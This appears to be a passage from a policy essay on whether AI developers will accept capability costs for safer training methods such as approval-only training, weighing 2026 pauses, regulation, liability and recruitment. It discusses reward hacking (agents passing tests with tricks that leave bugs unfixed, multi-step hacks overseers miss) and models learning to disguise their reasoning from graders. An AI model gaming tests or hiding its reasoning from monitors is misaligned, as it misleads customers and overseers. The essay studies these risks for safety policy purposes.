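OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Depending on when in October the shelved model would have come out, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) repeats OpenAI's claim that the successor beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on the Agents' Last Exam test, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's previous release, not the shelved model, but the result suggests that shelving the model delayed capability gains more than it permanently reduced them.

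Other decisions suggest that developers may not accept a capability cost. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is when a capability cost would hurt most. OpenAI said in September that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, but OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The accord that several leading companies signed with President Trump that month is voluntary. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves.

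Anthropic's policy may change again. The company plans a framework that covers the speed of research as well as the release of dangerous models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Why a pause is easier to accept

On the scale used above, six weeks without any progress would put a developer about 1.7 points behind, close to the assumed permanent handicap of 2 points. But once a pause ends, the developer can try to catch up, and reversing its decision wouldn't recover the lost time. A developer that used approval-only training would face the choice again with every model. It could recover the seven weeks by returning to outcome rewards, and would be most tempted to do so when a rival had just moved ahead.

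Incidents also make pauses easier to justify, because employees and customers have just seen what went wrong. A training method that prevents incidents removes that reminder of the risk. After two years without an incident, the method's lower scores would still show up in every benchmark comparison, but nobody could point to the accidents it had prevented.

Investors have so far tolerated delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped after it announced the pause, less than two weeks after the company joined the stock market. One rise in a share price is weak evidence, and investors might react differently if Anthropic announced that its models would remain behind competitors' models. OpenAI was short of computing power in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that can't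 serve everyone who wants its current model may lose fewer sales by delaying the next one.

Some of the restrictions adopted in 2026 apply beyond a single pause. OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Its agents therefore can't practise on the live web, although stored copies of web pages could partly replace that practice.

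After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* notes that the rule is experimental. Even if all progress stopped for those 14 days, the loss would be about 0.6 points per model, and the actual loss should be smaller because researchers can keep using older models.

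The closest precedent is OpenAI's stated practice of keeping its models' written reasoning away from the automated graders used in training, so that the models don't learn to disguise it. Like approval-only training, this practice limits what a developer may reward and applies across successive training runs. OpenAI may be giving up some performance, since a grader that saw the reasoning could reward careful thinking. But that loss could easily be small, whereas a developer that stopped passing later rewards back to earlier steps would give up the main way agents now learn long tasks.

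The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that developers will accept delays of several weeks and restrictions whose drawbacks seem small, but little evidence about whether they would accept a lasting 2-point handicap. They also test only part of Ought's forecast. The trouble came, and the companies responded with more isolation and monitoring and stricter release decisions, but they had no proven form of approval-only training to switch to.

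### What could change the incentive?

Organisations already accept a lasting loss of performance in order to oversee their employees. A bank that requires two employees to approve every large payment works more slowly for as long as the rule exists. It accepts the delay partly because regulators expect such controls and partly because fraud is expensive. AI developers could face similar pressures.

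*Shared rules* would help because competitors would have to accept a loss of capability too. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be difficult. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Amodei has concluded that only a law can ensure wide compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace.

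None of those five principles prescribes a training method, and a rule that did would be hard to enforce. Outside testers can measure what a finished model does, but someone would need to inspect the training code to confirm that training never passed later rewards back to earlier steps. Evaluators with the same access as employees could do that, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not provided the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

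Rules that limit capability could give developers a reason to accept a capability cost, even if the rules don't mention training methods. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI proposes that developers have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. If developers had to wait until they met those criteria, a training method that made models easier to monitor could save them time. For example, losing seven weeks in training would be worthwhile if it saved ten weeks at the threshold. But nobody has shown that approval-only training makes models easier to monitor, so its supporters would have to show that first.

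*Liability* would make developers pay for some of the harm that a safer method might have prevented. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with new legislation. thezvi agrees, and both think liability alone isn't enough. A made-up example shows why. Suppose a safer method would reduce a developer's annual sales of $50 billion by 1%, or $500 million, and would halve a 2% yearly chance of an accident for which courts would award $10 billion. That reduces expected damages by only $100 million a year. The award would have to reach $50 billion before the method paid for itself, and a smaller company might go bankrupt before paying that much.

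Recruitment may also matter. Amodei tells new employees who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Approval-only training could spread this way if one company used it and researchers valued it. But the first company would have to accept less capable agents before it knew whether others would follow.

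Finally, *reward hacking* could make outcome-trained agents less useful to customers. Suppose an outcome-trained agent attempts 100 software repairs and passes the tests on 60, but six of those are tricks that leave the bug in place. An approval-trained agent passes on only 50, but all 50 are genuine repairs. If each false repair harms the customer as much as a genuine one helps, the first agent's work is worth 54 − 6 = 48 genuine repairs and the second's is worth 50, so the approval-trained agent would be the better product despite its lower test score.

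This commercial pressure applies only to hacks that customers notice, and developers can often fix those without changing how they assign credit, as Z.ai did with its slides. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step hacks that overseers miss. Customers are unlikely to notice these either, so they won't ask developers to give up capability to prevent them.
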